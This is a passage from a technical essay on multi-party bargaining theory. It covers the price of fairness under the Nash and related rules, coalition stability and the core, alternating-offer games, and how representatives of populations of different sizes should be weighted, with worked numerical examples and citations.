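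The sum also depends on the units. Measuring one party's utility in units a thousand times smaller leaves the Nash outcome unchanged but can greatly change how much total benefit it gives up. Setting every ideal gain to 1 removes this ambiguity, but it implicitly assumes that everyone's best outcome is equally valuable, as relative utilitarianism does.

The limits don't hold without lotteries or some other way of mixing options. Suppose three parties must choose outright between A, which gives them gains of (0, 1, 1), and C, which gives (1, 0.01, 0.01). The Nash rule picks C, as in the earlier choice without lotteries. The total gain falls from 2 to 1.02, a loss of 49%, whereas the limit with lotteries is 17%.

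The limits also allow for any number of options, and a group that holds a lottery over only a few can lose much less. Suppose there are m options, none of them worse than disagreement for anyone. The proof for the Nash rule showed that G is at least M²/n. Choosing all the options with equal probability would give every party at least 1/m, so the geometric mean of the Nash gains is at least 1/m, and their ordinary average cannot be lower. Hence G is also at least n/m. Multiplying the two inequalities gives G² ≥ M²/m, or

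G/M ≥ 1/√m,

no matter how many parties there are. With ten options, the Nash rule therefore loses at most 68% of the total, even with a million parties. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and leximin on normalised gains keep at least 1/m, so they lose at most 90%.

In *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron studied rules that divide a budget among m projects and, for each of the n people, spend at least 1/n of the budget on projects that person approves of. They proved that no such rule can guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/√m of the highest possible total benefit. The Nash rule meets their condition, so this limit applies to it. If ten camps each want a different project, and the largest has 32% of the people while the others are equal in size, the Nash rule loses 52% of the highest possible total. With two camps, it loses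 at most about 17%, when the larger camp has about 71% of the people.

### Losses in typical cases

When preferences are random, the loss can vanish as the group grows. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) studied how to allocate indivisible goods to maximise the lowest utility when each party's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. They proved that the price of fairness tends to zero if the number of goods grows in proportion to the number of parties and very high values are rare enough.

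With a million parties and a million goods, everyone can probably get one of the roughly 14 goods they value most. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-off party still gets about 0.99999, so at most about 0.001% of the total benefit is lost. For other distributions, the loss can disappear slowly as the number of parties grows. If values are exponentially distributed, the worst-off party gets about 11.2, while the highest possible total averages 14.4 per party, so the loss could still be as much as 22%.

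These results concern goods that each party uses alone. When a large group makes a shared decision among a few options and the parties' preferences are unrelated, every option gives nearly the same total benefit. The choice of rule then hardly affects the total, unless the rule leaves gains unused, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does.

Real preferences are neither random nor designed to produce the worst case. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues used American flight data from two days of severe weather to simulate how four airlines could share take-off and landing slots. The simulation covered about 4,000 flights and 54 airports. Each airline's gain was how much its delays fell compared with the existing practice of prioritizing flights by the original schedule.

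| Measure of delay | Loss under Nash | Loss under leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per flight | 5–7% | 6–9% |
| Minutes per passenger | 21–23% | 27–31% |

When gains were counted by flight, the airlines had nearly equal ideal gains, and the Nash rule lost far less than the limit of 25%. When gains were counted by passenger, two airlines had about 1.6 times as much to gain as the others, because their flights carried more people. For ideal gains in that ratio, the formula of Cao and colleagues sets the limit at about 34%, and the measured loss was not far below that. Under both measures, maximising the total left at least one airline each day with no reduction in delay.

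Studies of organ transplants found similar results. Cao and colleagues cite Dickerson and others, who found that fairness reduces total benefit only slightly in the standard model of kidney exchange. They also cite Hasankhani and Khademi, who studied the American heart transplant system and found that the Nash rule gave up less total benefit than maximin.

### A simulated negotiation over an AI system

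*Bargaining Over Bias*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies bargaining to decisions about the fairness of AI systems, which designers usually make on their own. Its simulated stakeholders negotiate a contract whose terms are a limit on disparities, a weight for harm and a budget for accuracy. The study compares four negotiation protocols, including unanimity and Nash bargaining, and proposes a hybrid called Median-then-Nash, which uses medians to narrow the terms before Nash bargaining.

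In simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, the stakeholders reached agreement in every round under the hybrid and in none under unanimity. Total welfare was 4.06 under the hybrid and 2.54 under Nash bargaining, or 37% less. That gap is well within the theoretical limit of 60% for 20 parties with equal ideal gains. But it is not itself the price of fairness, which is measured against the highest attainable total, and the hybrid's total may be lower than that.

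The comparison also favours medians if satisfaction falls in proportion to the distance from a stakeholder's preferred value, because the median then maximises total satisfaction for any single term. A median gives little protection to someone with unusual needs, since it does not change when an extreme preference becomes more extreme. The welfare figures measure only stakeholders' satisfaction with the contract, not the AI system's effect on the people subject to its decisions.

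## Subgroups that can act on their own

The rules described so far assume that either all parties agree or everyone ends up at the disagreement point. This assumption is harmless with two parties, but n parties have 2ⁿ subgroups, counting the empty one and the whole group. That makes eight for three parties, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100. Some of these subgroups may do better on their own, as when most countries at a conference sign a treaty that the others reject.

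Suppose three parties can share 1.2 units of money if they all agree, any two can secure 1 without the third, and a single party gets nothing. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give each party 0.4. Any two parties then have 0.8 between them, so they do better by leaving and taking 0.5 each. The third party, who now has nothing, can offer one of the two 0.6 to change partners, and whoever is left out can make a similar offer.

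The core is the set of outcomes that no subgroup could improve on for all its members by acting alone. Here, an outcome in the core must give each pair at least 1. Adding the three conditions counts each party twice, so the three parties together would need at least 1.5. They have only 1.2 to share, so the core is empty.

More generally, suppose any m of n parties can secure 1. Each party belongs to a fraction m/n of the subgroups of size m, so if the whole group shares V, these subgroups get mV/n on average. None of them can get less than 1 in the core, so the core is empty unless

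V ≥ n/m.

If this holds, equal division is in the core. With a million parties, V must be at least about 1.000001 if 999,999 of them are needed to secure 1, and almost 2 if a bare majority is enough.

### The Nash rule with coalitional threats

Even when the core is not empty, the Nash outcome may lie outside it. Suppose parties 1 and 2 are the only pair that can secure 1. The core then contains every division of the 1.2 that gives those two at least 1 together and no party less than 0. The Nash rule still gives each party 0.4, so the pair gets only 0.8. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) selects the core outcome with the largest product of gains, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2).

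The coalitional solution treats what a subgroup can get differently from what a single party gets under disagreement. The Nash rule subtracts each party's disagreement utility before multiplying, so changing that utility usually changes the outcome. If parties 1 and 2 could secure only 0.7 together, however, the coalitional solution would still be 0.4 each, because that already gives parties 1 and 2 a total of 0.8. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, derive this treatment from versions of Nash's axioms and one new axiom. The new axiom applies when a rule is indifferent between two outcomes that no subgroup can block. It requires that the parties' gains can be enlarged by some set of factors, the same for both outcomes, with the rule still accepting the first outcome.

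*The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* also derives the solution from a negotiation in which randomly selected parties propose which team should form and how to divide what it earns. If the parties are very patient and always follow the same strategy, any efficient equilibrium gives them the coalitional Nash shares. But such an equilibrium may not exist, even when the core is nonempty. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games*, Okada proves that the ordinary Nash outcome can be a stationary equilibrium exactly when it belongs to what he calls the Nash core, a version of the core based on a consistency principle.

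An empty core need not prevent agreement if threats must be credible. Vohra and Ray require a subgroup that leaves to divide its earnings by the same rule as everyone else, so in the first example any pair that left would split its 1 equally. The outcome (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) is then stable, because the third party can offer a new partner only the 0.5 that the partner already has. Vohra and Ray prove that an efficient solution of this kind exists whenever utility is transferable, subgroups do not affect one another, and the whole group can earn at least as much as its parts can separately.

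The solution can still treat identical parties unequally, and it does not determine which of them get less. If a million identical parties share 1.2 and any 500,001 of them can secure 1, about half get roughly 0.000002 each and the rest get roughly 0.0000004 each.

### When leaving affects the others

Subgroups often affect one another. In one version of an example by Vohra and Ray, three identical countries decide how much to spend on controlling pollution. An amount z of control benefits every country by z and costs the provider z³/3. Acting alone, each country provides 1 unit and gets a net benefit of 2.67. If all three cooperate, each provides √3 units and gets 3.46. But if one leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating, which gives them 2.89 each, and the country that left gets 3.50 because it benefits from their efforts without sharing their cost. Every country would rather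 be the one outside, so the full agreement fails, and the total falls from 10.4 to 9.3.

More parties don't always make this problem worse. With four identical countries, full cooperation gives each 5.33. If one leaves, the remaining three are in the same position as the three countries above, so one of them leaves too. The first country to leave then gets 4.50, less than if it had stayed. Two countries that leave as a pair get 4.71 each, which is also less than 5.33. The full agreement is therefore stable with four countries but not with three.

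### The core in large economies

When a subgroup can act using only its own members' resources, the core can become very small as the economy grows. Suppose half of the people in a market each start with one unit of bread and the other half each start with one unit of wine. Each person's utility is the square root of the product of the two amounts they consume. An efficient trade between one bread owner and one wine owner gives the bread owner a share s of both goods and the wine owner the rest, so their utilities are s and 1 − s. If the market contains only these two people, every s from 0 to 1 is in the core.

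Now suppose there are two people of each type and s is 0.4. Two bread owners and one wine owner get 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4 in total. If they leave, they have two units of bread and one of wine, which can give them a total utility of √2, or about 1.414. All three can therefore gain. With Q people of each type, all the bread owners can leave with all but one of the wine owners, and this makes them better off unless

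(1 − s)/s ≤ √(Q/(Q − 1)).

The same argument with the types exchanged limits s from above.

| People in the market | Values of s in the core |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.414 to 0.586 |
| 20 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49999975 to 0.50000025 |

Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version in *A limit theorem on the core of an economy* (1963), using an economy that grows by adding equal numbers of people of every type. Starr (2010) gives the theorem in two steps. First, if people strictly prefer mixtures to extremes, everyone of the same type gets the same bundle at any core outcome. Second, if an outcome stays in the core no matter how many times the economy is copied, it is a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone buys the bundle they like best at common prices. In the example, bread and wine have the same price, so s is 1/2.

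The Nash outcome coincides with this limit only because the two types are symmetrical. If there are twice as many wine owners as bread owners, bread becomes more valuable, and the competitive equilibrium gives each bread owner a utility of 0.71 and each wine owner 0.35. The Nash rule gives everyone 0.47, because they would all get 0 without trade. One bread owner and one wine owner then get a total of 0.94, but they could get 1 by leaving and trading only with each other.

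When the core is empty, replicating the parties can also produce an outcome that is almost in the core. Suppose the market contains many copies of the three parties who can share 1.2, and any pair can still secure 1. Six people can form three pairs and get 0.5 each, which no subgroup can improve on. With 999,999 people, all but three can pair off, and the last three can share 1.2. If everyone splits the total equally, each person gets 0.0000003 less than 0.5. *The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game* shows that under quite general conditions, any sufficiently large replica has an outcome that no subgroup can improve on by more than a given small amount.

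These results hold because a small subgroup can do for its members nearly everything the whole group can. A thousand people can trade bread and wine among themselves, but they cannot set their own limit on a risk that affects the entire city. The condition V ≥ n/m applies to a total that stays fixed as the number of parties grows, so adding parties does not help there unless the subgroups also need more members.

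### Very many cooperators who cannot negotiate

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) applies bargaining theory to a case where nobody has a veto and the number of parties may be vast. The universe may contain many agents who reason much as humans do but are too far away for any contact. If someone on Earth decides to take these agents' goals into account, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere decide to do the same, and everyone may benefit. No agreement binds anyone, so an agent could choose to cooperate with only some of the others. Treutlein therefore asks whether a compromise among all of them would be stable.

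Even with three parties, the Nash outcome can give a subgroup less than its members could get on their own. In Treutlein's example, parties 1 and 2 can each produce 3 for itself, 2.5 for each of parties 1 and 2, or 2 for each of the three parties. Party 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others. If all of them act selfishly, everyone gets 3. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash outcome is (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), but parties 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is also unstable, because it too gives the largest gain to party 3, which contributes the least. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core.

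Whether a stable outcome exists depends on how parties who leave expect the rest to respond. Treutlein assumes that each party's utility is the sum of what all the parties produce for it, and that those who leave expect the worst response that could still be part of an efficient compromise among some subgroup. The second assumption excludes threats that would hurt the parties who carry them out. Using a theorem of Scarf's, he proves that under these assumptions the core, the set of stable outcomes, is never empty, however many parties there are.

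The core can be empty if those who leave instead expect everyone else to act selfishly. In another example, selfish behaviour gives parties 1 and 2 5 each and party 3 15, because party 3 benefits when the other two pursue their separate goals. If parties 1 and 2 cooperate, they get 8 each and party 3 gets at most 5. No feasible outcome gives parties 1 and 2 8 each and party 3 15, so somebody always has a reason to leave. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using selfish behaviour as the disagreement point.

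He proposes using as the disagreement point what each party could get alone if the others chose the efficient compromise that was worst for it. There is always a stable outcome that gives everyone at least this much, but the Nash rule may not select it. In the first example, the disagreement point is again 3 for everyone, so the Nash outcome does not change and parties 1 and 2 still do better by leaving. To guarantee stability, one would have to restrict the Nash rule to the core, as Compte and Jehiel do.

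### When a subgroup controls only its share of a decision

The Nash outcome is always stable if a subgroup's power is proportional to its size. Suppose the parties choose a lottery over shared options, and no option leaves anyone below their disagreement payoff. A subgroup of s parties out of n controls a fraction s/n of the lottery. It can object to a proposed lottery if its fraction can give every member at least as much as the proposal does, and at least one member more, even if members get nothing from the rest. A proposal is stable, or in the core, if no subgroup can object.

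Let g₁, …, gₙ be the gains under the Nash lottery, and suppose a subgroup objects with a lottery that would give gains h₁, …, hₙ if it had full probability. For every member i,

(s/n) × hᵢ ≥ gᵢ, so hᵢ/gᵢ ≥ n/s,

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. Adding the ratios for the s members therefore gives more than n. But by proportional fairness, the ratios for all n parties add up to at most n, and none of them is negative. So no subgroup can object.

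*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives this proof for people who either like or dislike each option. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) obtains the result for more general utilities, building on Duncan Foley's 1970 work. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) calls the full statement folklore. The same reasoning applies to dividing money. In the first example, the Nash rule gives a pair 0.8, its proportional share of the 1.2, and the pair leaves only because it can secure 1.

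Foley's approach resembles the competitive equilibrium in Debreu and Scarf's theorem, except that people share the options and pay different prices for them. Suppose each party has a budget of 1/n and pays uᵢⱼ/(n × gᵢ) per unit of probability of option j, where uᵢⱼ is party i's gain from that option and gᵢ is its gain from the Nash lottery. Each party then gets the same gain per unit of money from every option it values, so no lottery it can afford gives it more than the Nash lottery, which costs its whole budget. By proportional fairness, the parties' prices add up to 1 for every option the lottery uses and to no more than 1 for any other. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium.

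The payments also show how to divide the lottery equally among the n parties so that each party's share goes only to options that party values. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) uses this property to argue for the Nash rule when people pool money for shared projects. Contributors can regard their money as going only to projects they like.

The egalitarian rule lacks this kind of stability. In the two-camp example, 999,999 supporters of A control 99.9999% of the lottery but get A with a probability of only 1/2. Aziz and colleagues also prove that under the Nash rule, if s of the n people all like some option, their average utility is at least s/n, even if they disagree about everything else. A utility of 1 means that the outcome is always one the person likes.

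The result is harder to obtain without lotteries. When n voters elect a committee of k members, a subgroup of s voters can object by naming a set of up to ks/n candidates that they all prefer to the proposed committee. A committee is stable if no subgroup can object. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) starts from the Nash outcome with fractional seats and proves that a stable committee exists for up to eight voters.

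Harmful decisions, such as where to put a landfill, raise a different difficulty. Cookson and colleagues point out that a subgroup cannot sensibly take its share of such a decision, because the site it chooses may mainly harm people outside the subgroup. They propose two substitutes for the core and show that suitable Lindahl equilibria satisfy both in a class of problems that includes the division of chores. Outside this class, such equilibria can be quite unfair, but a rule that converts the costs into benefits still satisfies one of the substitutes. For a safety specification, the original result applies if every available option is at least as good as disagreement for everybody. If some options leave people worse off than disagreement, proportional power would let a subgroup impose part of that harm on others.

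### Negotiation as a game of offers

The core describes which agreements would last, but not how the parties reach one. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of bargaining, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If the other party refuses, the next offer comes one period later, when a given share is worth only a fraction δ as much. Only one equilibrium has threats that are all credible, and its outcome approaches the Nash outcome as the time between offers shrinks.

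With three or more parties who must all agree, this uniqueness disappears. Avner Shaked showed that with three parties and δ of at least 1/2, any division can be an equilibrium. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) sets out the strategies. Everyone expects a certain division and proposes it. If a proposer asks for more than that, one of the other two must be offered less than 1/2. Everyone then expects that party to receive the whole sum in the next round, so it refuses the offer and the proposer gets nothing.

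The strategies work with less patient parties as the group grows. With n parties, a greedy proposal always leaves at least one of the other n − 1 parties with less than 1/(n − 1), so the same threat works whenever δ is at least 1/(n − 1). In a group of a million, any division can be an equilibrium even if a one-period delay destroys 99.9998% of the value.

Changing the procedure can remove this multiplicity. In *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat*, a proposer whose offer is refused may be eliminated, but the refusal does not hurt the others. The expected payoffs are then unique, and they approach equal division as the risk of elimination becomes small. Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, instead replace the general negotiation with n − 1 two-party sessions, and one party leaves with an agreed share after each session. The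 game's only equilibrium also approaches the Nash outcome. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, connect a similar procedure to consistency.

A more common remedy is to consider only stationary equilibria, in which a party's offers and replies do not depend on what happened earlier. This excludes Shaked's punishments. Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) prove in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* that if the frontier of the feasible set is smooth, all stationary equilibria approach the Nash outcome as the time between offers shrinks.

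Their counterexample shows why smoothness matters. Parties 1 and 2 divide one unit, while party 3 can have a full unit whatever they decide. The Nash outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 1). The parties make offers in the order 1, 2, 3, and each accepts an offer that is worth as much as waiting for its own turn. Let a be what party 1 keeps when it proposes and b what party 2 keeps. Party 2's turn comes one period after party 1's, but party 1 must wait two periods after party 2's turn, because party 3 comes in between. So

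a = 1 − δb and b = 1 − δ²a,

which gives a = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ³). As δ approaches 1, a approaches 1/3 and b approaches 2/3. Party 3 has no stake in the dispute, but its place in the order gives party 2 twice as much as party 1.

More bystanders make this distortion much larger. If n − 2 of them come between party 2's turn and party 1's next turn, party 1 must wait n − 1 periods, and by the same calculation it gets 1/n of the unit and party 2 gets the rest. If half of the bystanders came before party 2 instead, the two would split the unit almost equally.

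Kultti and Vartiainen explain that when the frontier is smooth, every party can trade small amounts of utility with every other, so all of them bargain against one another in the same way. This is unrealistic when a large group must choose a lottery over a few options. A lottery over ten options can be adjusted in only nine independent ways, so most pairs among a million parties cannot trade with each other without affecting anyone else. The frontier then has kinks, and the order of offers may matter a great deal.

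When the parties only divide a sum, large numbers can make the order unimportant. Kultti and Vartiainen (2008), in *Bargaining with many players*, start with a small group that divides one unit and add copies of the group, each of which brings another unit. Here whoever refuses an offer makes the next one. The first proposer gets a bonus d, but with many copies, the cost to each group becomes negligible. The share yᵢ of each party of type i approaches the solution of

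yᵢ = vᵢ(yᵢ + d), with y₁ + … + yₙ = 1,

where vᵢ(x) is the amount that party i would accept now instead of x one period later. For example, suppose a delay of one period costs the first type 10% of the value and the second type 20%. Then y₁ = 9d and y₂ = 4d, so the shares are 9/13 and 4/13, or about 0.69 and 0.31. With only one party of each type, the first would get 0.71 if it proposed first and 0.64 if it did not.

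This limit is close to the Nash outcome but not equal to it. If the time between offers also shrank to zero, the shares would reach the Nash outcome for these preferences, about 0.68 and 0.32. Kultti and Vartiainen note that adding parties while keeping the sum fixed leads directly to the Nash outcome, because each share becomes so small that the frontier is almost flat.

In the stationary equilibria of such games, the parties typically agree at once, but real negotiators often begin by announcing demands that they find hard to retreat from. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) adds such announcements to a game of offers. Before each round, every party can commit to refusing anything below a chosen share, and each commitment holds with a fixed probability. If all parties must consent, there is always an equilibrium with inefficient delay, and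 the delay gets worse as the number of parties grows. An equilibrium without delay exists only if commitments are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough. Requiring the consent of all parties but one eliminates the delay in every stationary equilibrium, because a party that demands too much risks being left out.

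## Representatives of populations of different sizes

States, firms or associations usually bargain on behalf of large populations. This greatly reduces the number of parties, but someone has to decide how much weight each representative gets and what it reports about the people it represents.

### Weights as numbers of people

The weighted Nash rule maximises

g₁^w₁ × g₂^w₂ × … × gₘ^wₘ,

where gⱼ is the gain of representative j and wⱼ is its weight, a positive number. Only the ratios between weights matter. If the representatives divide a sum of money and value it linearly, each gets a share proportional to its weight. Even a party with a tiny weight keeps its veto.

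Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing these weighted rules in 1972. Kalai (1977) showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that a party with twice the weight of another gets what it would get under the ordinary Nash rule if there were two copies of it. Vazirani states this result for any number of parties and any whole-number weights.

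To see why, suppose n people belong to m groups, and the kⱼ members of group j are interchangeable. The Nash rule then gives all members of a group the same gain. If it didn't, the members could swap positions, which leaves the product unchanged, and a lottery over all such swaps would give each of them the group's average gain. That would raise the product, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. So we only need to compare outcomes in which everyone in group j has the same gain gⱼ. This gain appears kⱼ times in the product, which is therefore

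g₁^k₁ × g₂^k₂ × … × gₘ^kₘ.

If a representative of k identical people has weight k, it gets them what they would have got by bargaining separately. It can report either a typical member's gain or the group's total, since the two differ only by the constant factor k.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Without such weights, people can lose by bargaining jointly. Three parties who split a total of 1 under the Nash rule get 1/3 each. If two of them send a single bargainer with the same weight as the third party, the pair and the third party get 1/2 each, which leaves each member of the pair with 1/4. Harsanyi pointed out this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977.

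If c of n parties merge into one, each member gets 1/(c(n − c + 1)), which is less than 1/n unless the bloc contains only one party or all of them. When half a million people out of a million merge, each of them gets about 1/250,000 of their earlier share. The loss occurs because the merged bloc represents more people than each of the other parties does. If the whole million form 1,000 blocs of 1,000 people, everyone still gets a millionth.

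In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues accept the paradox and treat a bloc as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. Their rule raises the gain of each member of a bloc of size c to the power 1/c, so every bloc has a total weight of 1. Their explanation for the paradox is that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which benefits outsiders.

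Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, showed that five other solutions for groups coincide with this one when no subgroup can gain anything alone. They also derived this solution from Nash's axioms by replacing symmetry with two conditions: interchangeable members of the same bloc get the same payoff, and when everyone divides a fixed sum, all blocs get the same total, whatever their size. The paradox follows directly from the second condition, which is reasonable for companies in a joint venture but hard to defend when the blocs are populations.

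Merging can still benefit the parties that merge if they can secure something together without the others. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, examines a case in which three parties can share 5.19 and the third can secure 2.69 alone. If the other two can secure 2.5 together, merging raises what each of them can expect from 1.22 to 1.25, because the outsider can no longer play them off against each other. If they can secure only 2, merging lowers it slightly, from 1.135 to 1.125.

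Vidal-Puga (2012) proposes letting members keep their rights to talk. Each bloc first agrees on a proposal, and the chance that its proposal goes to the other blocs is proportional to its size. In the second version of the example, the pair gets two thirds of the surplus over what the two sides can secure separately, instead of half. Each member gets 1.167, so merging benefits them again. Vidal-Puga found that the paradox disappears in all convex games, where a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

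Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterised a family of solutions in which a group of size c has bargaining power proportional to c^α, with α ≥ 0. Setting α = 0 gives every group the same power, and α = 1 gives each group power in proportion to its size. The table shows what members of a bloc keep when they divide a sum of money with outsiders who bargain alone.

| α | Two of three parties merge | 500,000 of 1,000,000 merge |
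|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 75% | 0.0004% |
| 1/2 (square root) | 88% | 0.28% |
| 1 (population) | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 120% | 200% |

The choice of α seems minor with three parties, but with a million, any value other than 1 creates a strong reason either to split up or to merge.

### What a representative reports

Kalai's result assumes that the members of a group are identical. When they differ, the representative has to combine their gains into one number, and the obvious choice is the average. Averaging treats a bloc of two people with gains of 0.01 and 1.99 the same as a bloc with gains of 1 and 1. It leaves out the marginal weights that the Nash rule would give the people in the first bloc, which are 100 and about 0.5.

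Suppose this bloc and a third party choose between two options. The first gives all three people 1. The second gives the bloc's two members 0.01 and 1.99, and the third party 1.01. The bloc's average is 1 under both options and the third party prefers the second, so a Nash rule that uses averages selects the second with certainty. If the three people bargained separately, the Nash rule would give the second option a probability of only about 0.5%.

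The geometric mean avoids this problem. For a bloc of k people, it is the k-th root of the product of their gains, so raising it to the power k gives back the product. If representatives report the geometric means of their blocs' gains and have weights equal to their blocs' sizes, they reproduce the Nash outcome among individuals exactly, however much the members differ. In the example, the bloc's representative reports 1 for the first option but 0.14 for the second.

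In a large bloc, one person's loss barely changes the geometric mean, just as it barely changes the result of the Nash rule in a large group. Losses to a sizeable minority do lower the geometric mean noticeably. Suppose that in a region of a million people, 10,000 fall from a gain of 1 to 0.01 while everyone else rises from 1 to 1.01. The average stays at 1, but the geometric mean falls by 3.6%.

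Averages also make the result depend on where the boundaries lie. Suppose 60% of the people in each of two regions support option A and 40% support option B, with everyone gaining 1 from their favourite and nothing from the other. If A has probability p, the average gain in each region is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

Both representatives want p as high as possible, so the supporters of B get nothing. If the same people were instead divided into one region of A supporters and one of B supporters, population weights would give B a probability of 40%. With geometric means, B gets 40% in both cases.

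The average can be used even when some members lose, whereas the geometric mean requires every gain to be positive and so preserves every member's veto. If 27 representatives report averages, the agreement has to satisfy only 27 conditions instead of hundreds of millions. However, a region whose two residents have gains of −0.5 and 2.5 can consent on behalf of both, even though one of them loses. Unlike the geometric mean, averaging also requires comparable units of utility within the bloc.

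The geometric mean of members' gains from a lottery can't be calculated from the geometric mean for each option alone. In a region split evenly between A and B, the geometric mean is 0 under either option but 1/2 under a coin toss between them. To check whether a proposed lottery is proportionally fair, and therefore the Nash outcome, each representative can divide each member's gain from an option by that member's gain from the lottery, and report the sum of these ratios for each option. With ten options, each representative reports ten numbers, whether it represents three people or a hundred million.

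The egalitarian rule needs no population weights if each representative reports the smallest gain among its members, since the smallest of these reports is the smallest gain in the whole population. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if each representative reports the smallest fraction of their own ideal gain that any member receives. But under both rules, a single person then determines what each representative reports, even in a country of a hundred million.

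### Equal, square-root and population weights

Suppose all 900,000 people in one region support A and all 100,000 in another support B. Under the weighted Nash rule, three common ways of setting the weights give the following results.

| Weights | Probability of A | If they divide money instead: amount per person in the smaller region |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 9 times as much as in the larger |
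| Square root of population | 75% | 3 times as much |
| Population | 90% | The same |

International climate talks treat Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with about 1.4 billion, as one party each. Weighting by population would give India about 140,000 times Tuvalu's weight, and weighting by the square root of population would give it about 370 times.

The square-root rule comes from voting theory. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, during discussions about a successor to the League of Nations. Suppose the people in a district of N voters each vote yes or no as if tossing a fair coin, and their representative follows the majority. One person's vote matters only if the others tie, which has a probability of about √(2/(πN)), or 8% with 100 voters and 0.08% with a million. Because this probability is inversely proportional to the square root of N, giving everyone the same influence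 requires each representative's power to be proportional to the square root of N.

In such a vote among N people, the winning side's margin averages about 0.8 × √N, so a "yes" from a district of a million people reflects an average lead of only about 800 votes.

*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) extended the analysis from yes-or-no votes to choices along a scale, such as a tax rate. Each representative adopts the position of the median voter at home, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the representatives' positions. A given voter in a constituency of N voters is the local median with probability 1/N, so equal influence requires that a representative's chance of being decisive grow in proportion to N. If all voters' opinions are independent, square-root weights are enough, because the medians of large constituencies vary less and so lie near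 the centre more often, which raises their representatives' chance of being decisive by another factor of √N.

This advantage disappears when whole constituencies lean in different directions, and the weights should then be proportional to population. In large constituencies, even a slight common leaning is enough. If opinions are normally distributed and a constituency has 100 voters, a correlation of about 0.015 between their opinions makes the common leaning affect the median as much as individual differences do. With a million voters, a correlation of 0.0000016 is enough. The case for square-root weights therefore looks weak for real countries, whose citizens surely have more in common than that.

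The case for square-root weights is even weaker in a Nash bargain. The square root compensates for information lost in a yes-or-no vote or a median, but representatives in a bargain can report how much their people gain. If each representative reports the geometric mean of the members' gains, weighting representatives by population gives the same outcome as a bargain among all the individuals, whether or not the members agree with one another.

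Koriyama and co-authors give a different argument for weights that rise less than in proportion to population. They consider a series of majority decisions and assume that each additional decision that goes someone's way is worth less to that person than the last. Under this assumption, small groups deserve extra weight because they would otherwise rarely win. The Nash rule already gives more weight to those who have gained little, so combining it with these weights would count the same concern twice.

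### Bargaining in the shadow of a vote

Many committees look for consensus but can fall back on a vote. Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano model this situation in *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory*. Any coalition large enough under the voting rule can enforce an agreement, so the rule influences even agreements that everyone accepts. In *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives* (2008), they propose a "neutral" voting rule, based on the Nash solution, for representatives of groups of different sizes.

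If the voting rule determines the representatives' weights in a Nash product, Kalai's result implies that these weights should be proportional to population, at least when each group's members have similar interests. Allocating votes in proportion to population doesn't guarantee proportional weights. Suppose three representatives have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The second and third are equally powerful, because each can form a majority with the first but they can't form one together. The Shapley–Shubik index measures power by how often a member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join in random order. It gives the three representatives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

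The Council of the European Union has used several compromises between giving states equal votes and giving them votes in proportion to population. Under the Treaty of Nice, votes were roughly proportional to population raised to the power 0.48, according to Kurz and colleagues. Germany had 15.9% of the population and 8.2% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% and 0.9%, so Malta had more than 15 times as many votes per citizen as Germany.

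The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these votes with a double test. Many decisions need the support of 55% of the member states, currently 15, representing at least 65% of the population (Petróczy and Csató, 2023, *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*). This combines equal weights with population weights. Any 13 states can block a decision, however few people they represent. A smaller group can block one only if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the population. The later version of the study, *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, examines how power would shift if the threshold for states were anywhere from 11 to 20 and the population threshold anywhere from 51% to 80%.

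### Who sets the weights

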